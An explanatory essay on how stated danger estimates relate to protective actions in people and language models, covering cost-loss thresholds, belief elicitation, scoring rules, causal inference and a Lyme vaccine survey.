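# Stated danger and chosen action: how the link is measured in people and language models

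## Danger estimate, threshold and action

People and language models do not always act in line with the danger they state. A person may call a river dangerous and swim in it anyway, and a language model may rate a plan as risky and then carry it out. Researchers who study this link ask how well the stated danger predicts the action, and whether the belief behind the statement helps to cause it. Both questions require separating the danger estimate, which is how likely the person or model judges harm to be, from the threshold, which is how likely harm must be before they act to address it.

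Two households on the same riverside street get a flood warning, and both stay home. The Millers stay because they think a flood is very unlikely. The Parks think a flood is fairly likely, but they can't afford a hotel and a week without wages. A neighbour who saw only that both families stayed couldn't tell that they judged the danger differently.

A household's danger estimate is how likely or how severe it believes harm to be, whether or not it tells anyone. Its stated estimate is the answer it gives when asked, in words or on a scale from 0 to 100. Its action threshold is the danger estimate above which it would leave. The Millers have a low danger estimate, and the Parks have a high action threshold.

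### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability of harm if the household does nothing, L the loss that harm would bring, C the cost of protecting, and e the share of the loss that protection prevents. A household that stays loses pL on average. A household that leaves pays C for certain, and still loses on average the part that leaving cannot save, p(1 − e)L. Leaving is cheaper when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

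p × L × e > C.

Dividing both sides by eL gives the action threshold: leave when p exceeds C/(eL).

Suppose both households stand to lose 10,000 and leaving would save all of it, so that e = 1.

| | Cost of leaving (C) | Action threshold | Danger estimate (p) | Average loss that leaving would prevent | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Millers | 200 | 2% | 1% | 100 | Stay |
| The Parks | 1,500 | 15% | 10% | 1,000 | Stay |

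Both families stay, although their estimates differ tenfold. The Millers would leave if they shared the Parks' estimate of 10%. The Parks would leave, without changing their estimate, if leaving cost them as little as it costs the Millers. The thresholds also depend on e, the share of the loss that leaving prevents. If leaving saved only half the loss, because the furniture stays behind, both thresholds would double, to 4% and 30%.

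A cost of 1,500 is plausible. SCETV, South Carolina's public broadcaster, reported an estimate that two or three days away from home could easily cost $1,000 in lost wages, meals and hotel bills.

The rule comes from weather forecasting, where people have to decide whether to act on a probability. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the underlying model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, credit Thompson with the simple form (act when p exceeds C/L) in 1952 and Murphy with the extension to partial protection in 1976. Richardson's general version assigns a separate cost to each of the four combinations of acting or not and harm occurring or not. The threshold is again C/(eL), the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent.

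Thresholds vary widely between occupations. Richardson lists published ratios of cost to loss of 0.03 for raisin growers deciding whether to protect a drying crop and 0.125 for road crews deciding whether to grit in winter. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) takes 1/10 as typical for users of weather warnings. If a raisin grower and a road crew each see a 5% chance of harmful weather, the grower should act and the crew should not, because 5% is above the grower's threshold and below the crew's.

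### Risk attitude and risk sensitivity

The rule so far assumes a risk-neutral household, one that cares only about its average expense over the long run. Richardson thinks most people are not risk-neutral, so he replaces money with the value the household puts on each outcome. Losing nothing scores 1 and losing the full 10,000 scores 0. With full protection, the threshold is 1 minus the score the household gives to paying C for certain. If the Parks score outcomes in proportion to money, paying 1,500 scores 0.85 and their threshold is still 15%. If they dread the big loss enough to score the sure payment 0.95, the threshold falls to 5%, and at their estimate of 10% they would now leave.

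Stephenson reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to feelings. He simulated a user who receives 30 forecasts, for example one a day for a month, of a hazard that strikes one day in 30. Protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The user should accept false alarms on about 8% of the harmless days to minimize the average total loss, but on 23% to limit losses in bad months. Someone who protects more often than minimizing the average loss would require may just be trying to avoid ruin.

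Risk attitude is how cautiously or boldly a decision-maker acts at a given danger estimate. Because this definition concerns behaviour, the Parks count as bold for staying at 10%, where the Millers would have left, even though they differ from the Millers only in what leaving would cost them. A difference in risk attitude is good evidence of a difference in temperament only when everyone faces the same costs and losses.

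Risk sensitivity is how much the action changes when the danger estimate changes. Under the strict rule, the probability of acting jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. In real data the change is more gradual, and researchers fit a curve to it. The estimate-to-action mapping is the rule or fitted curve that gives the probability of each action at each stated estimate. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) fits such curves to both people and language models, and measures risk attitude by the curve's average height and risk sensitivity by its slope. A slope near zero would mean the decision-maker's choices hardly depend on its own danger estimates.

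Howard and colleagues asked nearly 500 firms in and near Dallas–Fort Worth what they would do if the chance of a tornado at their location were 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They counted a firm as responding actively if its chosen actions averaged more than 5 on a ten-point scale that a focus group had drawn up. The shares of firms responding actively were 19, 51, 64 and 84%, respectively. This gradual rise does not show that any individual firm responds gradually, because firms with different sharp thresholds could produce the same pattern.

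The questionnaire recorded what firms said they would do, not what they did, and a firm told "50%" may have privately believed something else. Even so, firms given the same probability intended to act differently. The rule doesn't explain why 16% would not respond actively to a tornado they were told was certain, unless responding would cost them more than it could save or the scale missed what they planned to do. The survey data can't resolve this because Howard and colleagues did not measure preventable loss separately. They calculated it by dividing the cost of responding by the probability at which firms said they would respond, which assumes that firms follow the rule.

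### From observation to action

A household has to form a danger estimate before it can compare it with a threshold. Sun and colleagues break the process into four steps: observation, factual belief, contextual belief and decision. In the flood example, the observation is the reading on the river gauge. The factual belief is that the water will reach the street by midnight. The contextual belief is what this means for the household, such as a 10% chance of water in the house, and is the same thing as the danger estimate. The decision is whether to leave or stay.

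People can misread the danger at either of the early links. The Millers may get the facts wrong, for instance by mistaking the gauge reading for last night's. Or they may be right that the water will reach the street but wrong about how high their doorstep is.

People's tolerance for danger affects the last link, between their estimate and their action. The Weather Network's *Why don't people evacuate disasters?* describes a study from the Yale School of the Environment that gives several examples. As Hurricane Harvey approached the US Gulf Coast, some of the people who held parties there thought their homes would probably flood and expected to help one another rebuild. Farmers on Mount Merapi, an Indonesian volcano whose 2010 eruption led to more than 300 deaths, judge that the benefits of living there outweigh the hazard. One benefit is that their presence in the danger zone obliges local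 government to pay attention to them.

A household can also fail to act on its own estimate. It thinks the danger is above its threshold but puts off packing until the road is under water. The Yale researchers found that many people in the Japanese floods and mudslides of July 2018 did not respond to the initial warnings and waited for a phone call from family or a visible change in the landscape. They could have failed to act on their estimate, or they could equally have misread the danger, if the official warning had not raised their estimate and the phone call did. An observer who sees only that people stayed cannot tell which it was, because the same choice fits many combinations of estimate and threshold.

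People who see a natural hazard as a high risk do not consistently do more about it, a pattern called the "risk perception paradox" after a 2013 review by Wachinger, Renn and colleagues, *The Risk Perception Paradox*. The threshold rule partly explains this, because someone with a high estimate of the danger still won't act if their threshold is higher. In *Risk tolerance as a complementary concept to risk perception of natural hazards*, Anderson, Moure and colleagues think that researchers have paid too little attention to tolerance. They surveyed residents at three European sites exposed to landslides, floods or algal blooms, and asked whether they intended to support local projects such as planted slopes and water-retention basins. At all three sites, perceived risk combined with a measure of how much risk people would tolerate predicted these intentions better than perceived risk alone.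 An intention to support such projects may not lead to action, and it is very different from a decision to leave home at night.

### What a "risk rating" measures

The p in the rule is a probability, but people who fill in a questionnaire about risk may be reporting something else. Anderson and colleagues asked residents whether damaging events were frequent, whether they felt concerned, and whether they expected the hazard to affect their own health, property or recreation. These questions are about probability, feeling and consequences, and a person can give a high answer to one and a low answer to another. Someone may think that a landslide is very unlikely but would be terrible, and worry about it a great deal. How vulnerable people feel may be more closely related to how much they worry than to how likely they think the event is.

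Another, more serious ambiguity is that "How likely is your house to flood?" could mean with sandbags in place or without them. A family that stacked sandbags over the weekend might truthfully answer 2%, when it would have said 20% on Friday. A researcher who surveyed the street on Monday would find low ratings in the protected houses and high ratings in the unprotected ones, and might wrongly conclude that fear makes people take fewer precautions. The rule uses the danger if no precaution is taken, so researchers have to ask for that explicitly.

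The same care applies to language models. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one word or fragment of a word at a time. The researcher gives the model a text, called the prompt, which asks for a number to get a rating or lists the permitted choices to get an action. The researcher then reads the rating or action from the model's reply.

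Sun and colleagues collected both concurrent and retrospective ratings. In their investment task, the model receives one prompt with 60 steps of price changes for three assets. It has to name the trends, rate overall market risk from 0 (calm) to 100 (turbulent), and divide its money among the assets. This rating is concurrent because the model gives it when it makes its choice. In their drone task, the model steers across a grid in an unseen wind, choosing up, down, left or right at each step. It rates how dangerous the environment was only after the flight, in response to another prompt that contains the flight record, including collisions. This rating is retrospective, and the model has already been shown the outcome when it gives it.

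None of these ratings is a probability p, so they can't be compared with C/(eL) to judge whether a choice was right. A market risk of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of losing money, and a danger rating of 60 for a drone may combine the likelihood of a crash with its severity. The ratings can still be used to test whether a model acts more carefully as its own rating rises, and whether two models that give the same rating act the same way.

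### Why the two need different remedies

If the Millers are wrong about the river, they need better information. *Innovative Study Tests How People Respond to Flood Warnings Under Pressure*, from Homeland Security News Wire, describes a game that University of Vermont researchers ran with 746 people. Players received flood messages on a simulated phone and chose whether to evacuate or prepare at home. Those who saw a map of where the water would go chose appropriately 77.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for those who saw a commonly used infographic, and they chose faster. Players had money at stake for speed and accuracy, but no pets, jobs or hotel bills to consider. The game therefore tests whether clearer information helps people who misread the danger, and it provides little evidence about people in the Parks' position.

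The map is useless for these people because they already believe it. They would be more likely to leave if C, the cost of leaving, were lower. A person interviewed by Connecticut Public (2018) described employers who told staff they would lose their jobs if they left before a storm and couldn't get back. The same report included a suggestion to tell people about shelters that can handle their medical needs, which is information about the cost of leaving rather than about the storm.

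Many people presumably need both kinds of help. Chapman University's *Why Americans Don't Evacuate* (2018) lists the reasons survey respondents gave for not evacuating: protecting the home from damage or looting (43%), having survived earlier disasters (34%), pets (34%), the cost of gas, food and lodging (32%), disability (14%) and lack of transport (14%). The shares total well over 100%, so some respondents must have given more than one reason. Only having survived earlier disasters looks like a low danger estimate. The other reasons mostly concern the expense of leaving or what people might lose if they left.

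A single family can be hard to classify. WFTV's *Stone Island residents refuse to leave as St. Johns River flooding continues* quotes a Florida father who stayed in a flooded neighbourhood because he still had bills to pay, which makes him sound like the Parks. But he also said his big truck got the children safely through the water to school, which is closer to the Millers. The county offered temporary housing, and only a handful of residents asked for it. It also brought in showers and washing machines for those who stayed. These make staying less harmful, so under the rule they lower L and raise the threshold for leaving.

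A language model may also choose a dangerous action either because it underestimates the danger or because it goes ahead despite a high estimate. Sun and colleagues argue that standard tests cannot distinguish a model that misjudges risk from one that prefers it. If a model rates the danger of a hazardous plan at 10 out of 100 and goes ahead, better information about the danger might stop it. A model that goes ahead after rating the same plan at 90 has already reported the danger, so the change needed is in how it acts on a rating that high.

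## What reports and choices can show in principle

A household's choices about flood protection may not reveal how likely it thinks a flood is. Suppose one household puts the chance of a flood at 0.10 and would lose $10,000, while another puts the chance at 0.02 and would lose $50,000. Both have an expected loss of $1,000. If sandbags that prevent the whole loss cost $800, both households buy them, and if the sandbags cost $1,200, neither does. The two households make the same choice at every price, so varying the price would reveal only that the chance times the loss is $1,000. Economists call it an identification problem when several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind won't separate them.

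Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski worked out what six imaginary types of proposer would do, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations. With $100 to split, a purely selfish proposer offers $25 if he thinks an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance and that the chance rises with the offer, reaching certainty at $50. He offers $50 if he thinks the chance starts at zero and reaches certainty at $50. Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish.

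Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities, as economists who run surveys have increasingly done since the early 1990s. The alternative is to assume that people know the true odds, which he finds implausible because they would have to solve the same statistical problems as the economists studying them. He explains why researchers need these reports but mostly leaves aside whether the reported numbers match what people believe.

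### Recovering beliefs from bets

An older approach relies on choices but changes the stakes. If both households bet on the flood for the same prize, the size of their flood losses should no longer affect their choices.

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey explained how to infer the strength of a belief from a choice. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask, though the detour would take time. If he would accept a detour up to a tenth as bad as taking the wrong road, but no worse, he must think there is a 10% chance that he is on the wrong road. This applies the threshold rule in reverse, using the longest detour he would accept to work out the probability he assigns.

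The calculation requires a number for how much he would mind taking the wrong road. Ramsey's method starts with a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. If he prefers one prize to another but doesn't mind which side of the coin carries the better prize, he must think the two sides equally likely. The coin can then be used to measure value, because a prize that he finds exactly as good as a coin toss between a better prize and a worse one lies halfway between them. Once every outcome has a value, his degree of belief in the flood can be calculated from his choices. If he is indifferent between a sure gain worth 1 and a bet worth 10 if it floods and 0 if it doesn't, his degree of belief is 10%.

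Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, decided against simply asking people which of two events they think more probable. He argued that a state of mind has little to do with a theory of decisions if it affects only what someone says, and that if it affects other behaviour, a researcher can test for it there. In his example, a man is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. The researcher asks him to choose one and pays him a dollar if it is good. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good.

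To estimate the probability a person gives an event, the researcher can offer a choice between betting on the event and betting on tosses of a coin that the person is sure is fair. Someone who would rather bet on a flood than on four heads in a row, but would rather bet on three heads than on a flood, puts the probability of a flood between 6.25% and 12.5%. Other combinations of tosses narrow the range. The method assumes that people would bet on the same event whatever the prize. Savage thought this reasonable, although he accepted that someone might not bother to think carefully if the prize were only a penny.

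A single real choice also reveals very little. A hot man who picks a swim over a shower or a beer has not shown whether he prefers the shower to the beer. Savage describes a method he learned from W. Allen Wallis for finding the full ranking. The man ranks all three, the researcher draws two at random, and the man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank all three honestly.

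### When money is worth more in one outcome than another

In Savage's egg example, the researcher promises to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so the man has no stake in the eggs beyond the dollar. Nobody can promise to exchange the Parks' flooded house for a dry one. An extra $100 might matter far more to them after a flood than on an ordinary day, which would affect how they bet. Decision theorists call preferences state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which event occurs.

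The best-known case comes from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and Savage. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, works through several versions of it. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets. Suppose he thinks the chances are even but would enjoy everything half as much if she died. A $100 bet on her survival is then worth 50 to him, and the same bet on her death 25, so he bets as if her chance of surviving were two in three. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist could not detect the mistake from them. If he would stop caring about money altogether after her death, he would bet as if her death were impossible.

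Some versions are easier to detect. Suppose that losing his wife would make Mr Smith cautious, so that he would then value a sum of money at only its square root. He can bet on her death, which he puts at 50%, or on her surviving and being home within a week, which he puts at 10%. For a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him, and the bet on her return is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. For a prize of $9, the bet on her death is worth 1.5 and the bet on her return is worth 0.9. His preferred bet changes with the size of the prize, which violates Savage's assumption and shows that something is wrong.

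Savage replied that such cases describe the outcomes badly. His book discusses a similar puzzle about someone who can afford only a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic and doesn't know whether it will be near water. Savage thought the real consequence of buying the racket might be sitting on a beach with a useless racket while everyone else swims, rather than just owning it. Likewise, Mr Smith's possible outcomes are "$50 and my wife is alive" and "$50 and my wife is dead", and he can value these differently without any state-dependence. Baccelli objects that Savage's method then requires ranking impossible options, such as one that gives Mr Smith "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her.

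The economist Jacques Drèze argues that probability and value affect a decision only through their product, so choices among bets reveal only that product. He proposes studying decisions that change the probabilities. In the opening example, suppose a pump would cut the chance of a flood by one percentage point. The household that would lose 10 should pay up to 0.1 for it, and the one that would lose 50 should pay up to 0.5. Their choices about the pump therefore reveal their losses, and dividing the expected loss of 1 by each loss gives the two probabilities, 0.10 and 0.02.

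Drèze's example is a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores with a storm building. The sailor can take on a volunteer crew, which makes a storm less likely to bring down the mast. He can also wait for tomorrow's forecast, which changes how likely he thinks the storm is. Together, the two options separate his beliefs from his values across the three possible outcomes (no storm, minor damage and a lost mast), which neither option does alone. Drèze concedes that the conditions for a full separation may fail in most real situations. The method also assumes that the crew doesn't change how the sailor feels about each outcome, apart from any fixed cost or nuisance of having them aboard.

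*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) uses hypothetical questions instead. Suppose a football fan can watch a match at the stadium or on television, and it might rain. The researcher asks him which he would choose if the chance of rain were 15%. The question supplies the probability, so his answer doesn't depend on his own belief about rain. His answers to enough questions like this show how much he values each combination of weather and activity, and comparing those values with his real choices shows how likely he thinks rain is.

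*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposed a version of Karni and Schmeidler's earlier system that needs less information. It requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with their preferences under one hypothetical set of probabilities. A later reply, *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, shows that the result depends on which hypothetical probabilities the researcher picks, so it need not be unique. The earlier system does give a unique result.

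That system requires people to compare prospects with different chances of rain, such as a wet day at the stadium and a sunny day at home. Baccelli points out that nobody ever makes such a choice, because people act on the beliefs they have and can't choose between sets of beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler respond that people sometimes come close. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land is choosing a different chance of dying. For an event outside the person's control, like Mr Smith's operation, the researcher still has to ask which prospect the person prefers. Savage wanted to avoid relying on what people say, but his successors had to do so for these cases.

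### Telling danger from safety, and being willing to act

Researchers who can observe many decisions and know which situations were dangerous can also use signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted in the 1950s from work on radar. It lets them measure separately how well someone tells danger from safety (sensitivity) and how strong the signs of danger must be before that person acts (the criterion).

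Suppose a household looks at the river every night and forms an impression of how bad it is. On safe nights the impression averages 0, on flood nights it averages 2, and in both cases it varies around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The household leaves whenever the impression exceeds its criterion. The theory measures sensitivity by

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

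where the hit rate is the share of flood nights on which the household leaves, the false alarm rate is the share of safe nights on which it leaves, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations.

| Household | Leaves on flood nights | Leaves on safe nights | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the river well, leaves readily | 84% | 16% | 2 | 1 |
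| Reads the river well, leaves reluctantly | 50% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Reads the river poorly, leaves readily | 50% | 16% | 1 | 1 |

The last two households leave equally often when there is a flood, so an observer also needs their false alarms to tell that one is reluctant and the other can't read the river. Sensitivity here means how well a household reads the river. This is different from risk sensitivity, because a household could read the river badly and still act in line with what it thinks it sees.

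The criterion still mixes belief with preference. A household that wants the best average result should leave when the signs it sees are at least a certain number of times as likely on a flood night as on a safe night. That number is the odds against a flood, multiplied by the loss from leaving needlessly and divided by the net gain from leaving before a flood. If a household thinks floods come one night in ten, and the gain is nine times the loss, the number is 9 × 1/9 = 1. If it thinks floods come one night in two, and the gain equals the loss, the number is also 1. The two households would use the same criterion despite their different beliefs about how common floods are.

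### Paying for honest reports

When researchers have to ask for probabilities, they can reward honesty by paying people according to a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, someone who wants the highest average payment does best by reporting exactly what they believe. The standard example is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. In one version, a household that reports a flood probability of r receives 1 − (1 − r)² if there is a flood and 1 − r² if there isn't.

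Suppose the Parks believe the chance is 0.10. If they report 0.10, they expect 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.91. If they exaggerate and report 0.30, they expect 0.87. If they report 0, they expect 0.90. In general, someone who believes p and reports r expects

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p.

This works for people who care only about the average payment. An honest report of 0.10 pays the Parks 0.99 if the street stays dry but only 0.19 if it floods. If they dislike that gamble, they can make the two payments more equal by moving their report towards 0.5. If they value a payment at its square root, their best report is about 0.17.

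They may also use the payment as insurance. If they think the chance of a flood is 10%, but a dollar would be worth twice as much to them after one, they should report a higher chance so that they are paid more when they need it most. Their best report is (2 × 0.1)/(2 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 18%. Mr Smith thinks his wife has a 50% chance of dying, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died, so he would report one in three, the same wrong probability that his bets implied.

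Researchers can remove the first distortion by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, because someone who maximizes expected utility has no reason to even out those chances. The insurance problem remains if the prize is worth more after a flood. Baccelli notes more generally that departures from risk neutrality cause trouble for standard scoring rules, and that state-dependent utility causes more.

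Most surveys don't pay people for accurate answers, so people have no reason to hedge but also no reason to think hard. A language model answering a prompt has no use for money, so a scoring rule can reward its honesty only if someone trains the model on the score.

### Four reasons why ratings and actions might go together

Suppose researchers survey a riverside street and find that households that rate the flood danger higher are more likely to leave. They can't tell from this correlation alone whether raising people's estimates would lead more of them to leave.

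The simplest explanation is that a household's danger estimate causes it to leave and also determines the rating it gives. To test this, researchers could give a random half of the households a better forecast, check that it changed their ratings, and see whether it changed how many left. The forecast must affect leaving only through the danger estimate. A flood map that also shows which roads are open makes leaving easier, so it might lead people to leave even if their estimate stays the same. Changing the rating itself is not a good test for people, because a family that rated the danger 60 would still leave if a researcher crossed out the number and wrote 20.

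The action might instead change the rating. A family that stayed may play down the danger to justify its decision, and a family that spent the night in a car park may insist that the danger was serious. Sun and colleagues collected their drone ratings after each flight, so those ratings may have a similar problem. Researchers can deal with this by asking for the rating before the choice. To test whether acting changes ratings, they could pay a random half of the households to leave and compare the ratings of the two halves.

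A common cause could also produce both the rating and the action without either affecting the other. In a hypothetical group of 100 households, half can see water at the kerb. Of these, 80% rate the danger as high, and 80% leave because of a family rule about water at the kerb. Of the other half, 20% rate the danger as high and 20% leave. Within each half, households that rate the danger as high are no more likely to leave than those that don't.

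| | Rated high | Of these, left | Rated low | Of these, left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can see water | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Can't see water | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All households | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

Across the whole street, households that rated the danger as high were more than twice as likely to leave. But if a campaign persuaded all 100 to rate it as high, 50 would still leave. Comparing households that see the same thing shows that the rating makes no difference, since 80% of those who can see the water leave whichever rating they gave. This comparison works only if the researchers know what the households saw. Otherwise, they need an experiment that changes the households' estimate of the danger without changing what they see.

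Finally, the question itself may create the estimate. A family may have no view on the flood until an interviewer asks them to rate the danger from 0 to 100. They say 60 and start packing. Their estimate causes their action, but a survey of such families would be misleading about neighbours whom nobody asked. Researchers can check for this by asking a random half of the street for a rating and comparing how many people leave in each half.

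The same check is especially important for language models, because a model that has just written a rating still has it in its context when it chooses, so the rating could influence the choice. Asking for the rating and the choice in separate prompts prevents this, but the model may then judge the danger differently each time.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, the family that started packing after the interview may also insist after leaving that the danger was at least 80.

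### How noise hides a real link

A weak correlation between ratings and actions is just as hard to interpret, because noisy measurements make real links look weaker than they are. A family might say 40 on Monday and 60 on Tuesday without having learned anything new. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real, lasting differences between people. If the rest is random noise, unrelated from one measure to the other, then

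observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the actions).

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904. Suppose the true correlation between danger estimates and a general tendency to take precautions is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.5 for the ratings and 0.6 for the record of actions. The observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.33. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the estimates would seem to account for about 11% of the variation in precautions when the true figure is 36%.

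If the researchers averaged four ratings from each family, and the errors were independent, the reliability of the ratings would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation would rise to about 0.42. Measuring several precautions instead of one would raise the correlation further. A single decision to stay or leave is a poor measure of a general tendency because it can depend on chance circumstances, such as whether the car was at the garage.

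The formula can also mislead. If the same bad mood makes a family both rate the danger higher and pack a bag, the errors in the two measures are related, and the observed correlation may be too high instead of too low. A researcher who underestimates the reliabilities will correct too much, sometimes producing an impossible correlation above 1. Even a correctly estimated correlation of 0.6 could come entirely from a common cause, such as the water at the kerb.

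### Is the belief what people say or what they do?

The discussion so far has treated the danger estimate as something that reports and choices both measure imperfectly. Philosophers disagree about what this estimate is, and whether it is closer to what people sincerely say or to what they are prepared to act on.

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey argued that the strength of a belief is how far someone would act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of an accompanying feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of, such as that the floor will hold. Ramsey's approach suits the study of risky choices, and it doesn't require people to know how strongly they believe something.

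Mr Smith's case is a problem for a simple version of this view. He is a surgeon who knows that his wife may die, but he wouldn't bet on it because money would mean nothing to him afterwards. If belief is just readiness to bet, he doesn't believe she may die. A defender can reply that his other dispositions also count, such as being ready to cancel a holiday or call her sister. But each of these depends on what he wants as well as on what he believes. Ramsey himself moved away from a psychological reading. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats degrees of belief as a consistency condition within the theory that people maximize expected utility. On that reading, a 10% degree of belief is part of what makes someone's choices fit together, and they may not be able to find it by introspection.

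The opposite view puts more weight on considered judgement. In *Alief and Belief*, Tamar Szabó Gendler (2008) discusses visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. They know it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it, yet they tremble and edge forward. Gendler says that they fully believe they are safe, and that the trembling comes from an alief, an automatic cluster of images, feelings and impulses set off by the sight of the drop. She separates the two mainly because beliefs respond to evidence. An engineer's report can settle what the visitors believe about the glass without stopping the trembling.

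Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, thinks this gives too much weight to what people profess. His example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is repeatedly surprised when a Black student makes a clever remark. Her judgement is considered and responsive to evidence, but it doesn't reflect much of how she treats people. Schwitzgebel takes a belief to be a broad pattern of dispositions to speak, act, feel and reason in certain ways. Juliet has only part of the pattern, so he describes her as in between believing and not believing. A drawback of his view is that it often gives no yes-or-no answer about whether someone believes something. He would say that such an answer about Juliet would mislead anyone who relied on it.

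Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have a belief is to speak and act in ways best understood by assuming that you have it. Davidson noticed that what someone says depends on both what they believe and what they mean by their words, just as a choice depends on both belief and desire, so their words alone don't identify the belief. If the Millers and the Parks both call a flood "fairly likely", one family may mean 10% and the other 60%. An interpreter has to work out beliefs, desires and meanings together, from everything the person says and does.

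This dispute affects what a study can find. If a researcher infers a family's estimate of the danger from its decision to leave, the two match by definition, and the study can't find a mismatch. The researcher needs evidence of the estimate other than that decision, such as a rating, a bet, or another precaution like moving the car uphill. If a family says that a flood is unlikely, moves the car uphill and stays at home, Ramsey would start from the fact that they moved the car, Gendler would start from what they said, and Schwitzgebel might decline to choose between the two.

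## Surveys and trials of protective behaviour in people

Most research on how people's danger estimates relate to their precautions uses surveys. Researchers ask people how likely they are to come to harm and what they are doing about it, then check whether the answers are correlated. When both questions come in the same interview, the correlation can have the wrong sign, as Weinstein, Rothman and Nicolich explained in a 1998 paper on what correlational data can reveal about precautions. People who have taken an effective precaution, such as stacking sandbags, may rightly report a lower risk than people who have done nothing, even if a high estimate made them act.

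The problem can get worse with time. In an earlier paper, Weinstein and Nicolich pointed out that people tend to take precautions soon after a threat appears. If a researcher starts a study late, most of the people who still haven't acted will be those who think they can't.

### The Lyme vaccine study

*Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior* (Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues, 2004) avoided this problem by first interviewing people before any of them had acted. A vaccine that was about 80% effective against Lyme disease, a bacterial infection people catch from ticks, had just gone on sale in the United States. In spring 1999, interviewers telephoned randomly chosen homeowners in three north-eastern counties where the disease was common. They asked those who had heard of the vaccine but had not had it whether they were likely or unlikely to get Lyme disease without it. Eighteen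 months later, the interviewers reached 745 of the original 1,005 people, asked whether they had had at least one of the three injections, and asked about their risk again.

The two interviews allowed Brewer and colleagues to test three hypotheses that researchers often confuse.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour motivation | A high danger estimate leads people to act | First rating and later vaccination | 10% of those who said "likely" had the vaccine, against 2% of those who said "unlikely" |
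| Risk reappraisal | Acting lowers the danger estimate | Change in rating among the vaccinated and among everyone else | Ratings fell substantially only among the vaccinated |
| Accuracy | Ratings reflect the precautions people currently take | Second rating and vaccination by then | 22% of the vaccinated said "likely", against 40% of the unvaccinated |

Forty-six people, or 6%, got the vaccine. After adjusting for age, gender, education and ethnicity, Brewer and colleagues found that the odds of vaccination were 5.81 times as high among people who had said "likely" as among those who had said "unlikely". The 95% confidence interval was wide (2.63 to 12.82) because so few people got the vaccine.

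Judging by the percentages, roughly 85% of the people who later had the vaccine initially thought they were likely to get Lyme disease, compared with about half of everyone else. By the second interview, the vaccinated were the less worried group. A researcher who had run only that interview would have found that worried people were less likely to be vaccinated, and might have concluded that fear puts people off vaccines. If the vaccine had reassured fewer people, and 60% of the vaccinated had still expected to get the disease, the researcher might have concluded instead that fear encourages vaccination.

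The fall in ratings among the vaccinated may reflect a change in the question. In the first interview, people rated their risk of Lyme disease if they did not get the vaccine. In the second, the interviewers dropped that condition for people who had been vaccinated, so these people rated their risk with the vaccine. Someone who had always thought Lyme disease likely without the vaccine and unlikely with it would have given a lower rating the second time without changing their mind. The fall suggests that people trusted the vaccine, but they may have thought ticks just as dangerous as before.

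The evidence for behaviour motivation is stronger, because everyone answered the same question before acting. Brewer and colleagues still say only that high estimates "appear" to lead to vaccination, since a common cause could explain the result. They found the same pattern after adjusting for signs of ticks, such as deer near the house, and for other precautions, such as wearing long trousers. But a conversation with a doctor could have both raised someone's estimate and persuaded them to get the vaccine.

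The odds ratio also makes the link seem stronger than it was. Nine in ten people who thought they would probably get Lyme disease did not get vaccinated. They may have thought three injections were too much trouble, or doubted that the vaccine was safe. Under the threshold rule, their estimates were high but apparently still below their thresholds.

### Rating the danger with and without precautions

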